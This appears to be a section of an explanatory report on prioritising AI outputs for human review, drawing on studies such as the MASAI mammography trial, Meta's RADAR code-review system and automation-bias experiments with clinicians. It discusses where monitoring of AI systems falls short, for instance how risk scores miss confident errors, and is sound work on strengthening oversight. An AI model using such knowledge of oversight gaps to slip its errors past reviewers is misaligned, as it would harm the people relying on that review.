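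The second measure also counts only corrections. A reviewer who can't determine a claim's correct scope can often still withhold the answer or add a warning. If withholding the answer removed 80% of the harm, a distortion of scope would score 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, more than any other error in the table. In terms of the value of information, "ease of correction" should be the share of the loss that the reviewer's best available action removes.

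Park and colleagues set the weights themselves, and the result is sensitive to them. When they added 0.2 to both components of ease, the review-value queue's advantage over the risk-only queue disappeared (0.888 against 0.881). When they changed the components at random by up to 0.3, the review-value queue still did better in 84% of trials. The comparison also favours the review-value queue because the type of error influences both the ease score and whether a rule can make the correction.

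The risk-only queue was also a weak baseline. With risk scores from a stronger checking program, exposure after repair was 0.767 for risk alone and 0.667 for review value, a smaller gap than in the original comparison. Removing telltale phrases from the answers shrank the original gap by about half, leaving exposure at 0.798 for risk alone and 0.721 for review value.

The benchmark's errors were synthetic, and no human reviewers took part. Real reviewers would miss some of the errors that the rules always corrected. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The benchmark is good evidence that two queues can find the same number of errors but prevent different amounts of harm, but doesn't show how much a real team would gain.

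### What a check costs

Park and colleagues assumed in their main test that every review takes the same effort. In practice, differences in review time can reverse the order of a queue. If the drug dose takes ten minutes to check and the formatting takes one, a perfect reviewer prevents 0.2 units of loss per minute by checking the dose and 0.5 by checking the formatting.

A brief check can also be a better use of time than a thorough one. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs by looking up figures, with a stated time loss of three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error. A full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes, so it is worth doing when the chance of an error is above 4.5% (27 minutes divided by 600). One lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all.

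In 27 minutes, the reviewer could check one brief fully or make one lookup in each of nine. If each brief has a 10% chance of containing an error, the reviewer would find 0.1 errors on average with the full check and 0.29 with the nine lookups. People may not choose their lookups as well as this reviewer, which found the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that whether a review is worth doing also depends on how many others are waiting. When the queue is long, a low-value check delays everything behind it, so the team should raise the score an output needs to enter the queue.

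### Triage with real reviewers

The best evidence that triage can save human attention comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

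| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The difference in their rate could be due to chance, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not materially worse. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also gives the detection rates in the first row.

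The program sorted the scans and also helped radiologists detect cancers, so the trial can't show how much triage achieved alone. At least one person still read every scan, and few AI oversight teams would have enough reviewers to do the same. Missed cancers are also usually discovered eventually, while a chatbot's wrong answer may never be.

The scores were much less useful for interval cancers, the ones that people miss at screening. In a retrospective comparison of two versions of the program, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%, so more than half would have gone to a single reader. Confident mistakes by AI systems are similarly hard to find. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied answers to financial questions and found that reviewing the 20% that looked least certain from the output caught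 only 7–25% of the confident errors, about what random review would catch. Scores based on the models' internal states caught 26–40%, but a team needs access to those states to calculate them.

Meta uses triage on a much larger scale for changes to its software, many of them written by AI. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves low-risk changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. When the paper was written, RADAR had assessed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The changes it reviewed were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused serious incidents one-fiftieth as often. RADAR is designed to select safe changes, so these figures do not show that automated review is better than human review.

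Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of incidents still come from unflagged changes.

### Reviewers change with the queue

Many triage studies take judgements people have already made and calculate what would have happened if those people had seen only some of the cases. This assumes that people judge a case the same way when an AI system refers it to them.

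Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who read case descriptions of patients with severe breathing problems and decided how to treat them. The results below cover decisions for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong. In the last row, the program withheld the prediction and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

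| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. Some may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. An oversight team could avoid this by not telling reviewers why an output is in their queue.

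The share of errors in the queue also matters. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. The students missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

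A queue of suspicious outputs may keep reviewers more alert than a random sample in which nearly everything is sound. If a team reviews its random sample separately, it may miss more of the errors there and underestimate the overall error rate. Mixing the random sample into the queue should help. Practice items with known answers may also help. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by making half of the practice images positive, although only 20% of the real images were.

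### Error probabilities from an adaptive test

RADAR relies partly on track records. It can approve changes from one of Meta's automated coding routines only after that routine has had few reversals and gone 60 days without a serious incident. An adaptive test could estimate the routine's chance of failure sooner, because item response theory uses a system's ability to predict how likely it is to fail on any calibrated type of task.

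With a discrimination of 1.5, a system of ability 1 has a 2% chance of failing a dosage task of difficulty −1.6. If an update lowers its ability to 0, the chance of failure rises to 8% and the expected loss rises from 2 to 8. The team could then move dosage answers up the queue before any patient received a wrong dose.

Such small probabilities are sensitive to errors in the estimated discrimination, though. If the task's discrimination is really 1.2, the original system's chance of failure is 4%, twice the estimate. An adaptive test provides little evidence on this because it rarely includes items this easy for the system. Teams should check predictions for dangerous tasks against direct samples of those tasks.

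Even a rough breakdown by task can be useful. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' earlier readings to train a program to decide who should read chest X-rays. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI advice 92.3%. Choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist brought no gain, but adding the option of a radiologist with AI advice raised accuracy to 97.5%, with people handling 38.2% of the cases. A version given only the condition in question, with no information about the image, did just as well. The researchers had to pool the radiologists' readings, so individual radiologists might not achieve this.

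An ability estimate doesn't include the loss from an error, the reviewer's chance of catching it or the time the check takes. It also doesn't show which of a system's answers to similar tasks are wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of the first system's work but 29.6% of the second's. The second system's errors may have been easier to spot in advance. A team can learn whether this is true of a system only by comparing the risk scores for individual outputs with human verdicts on them.
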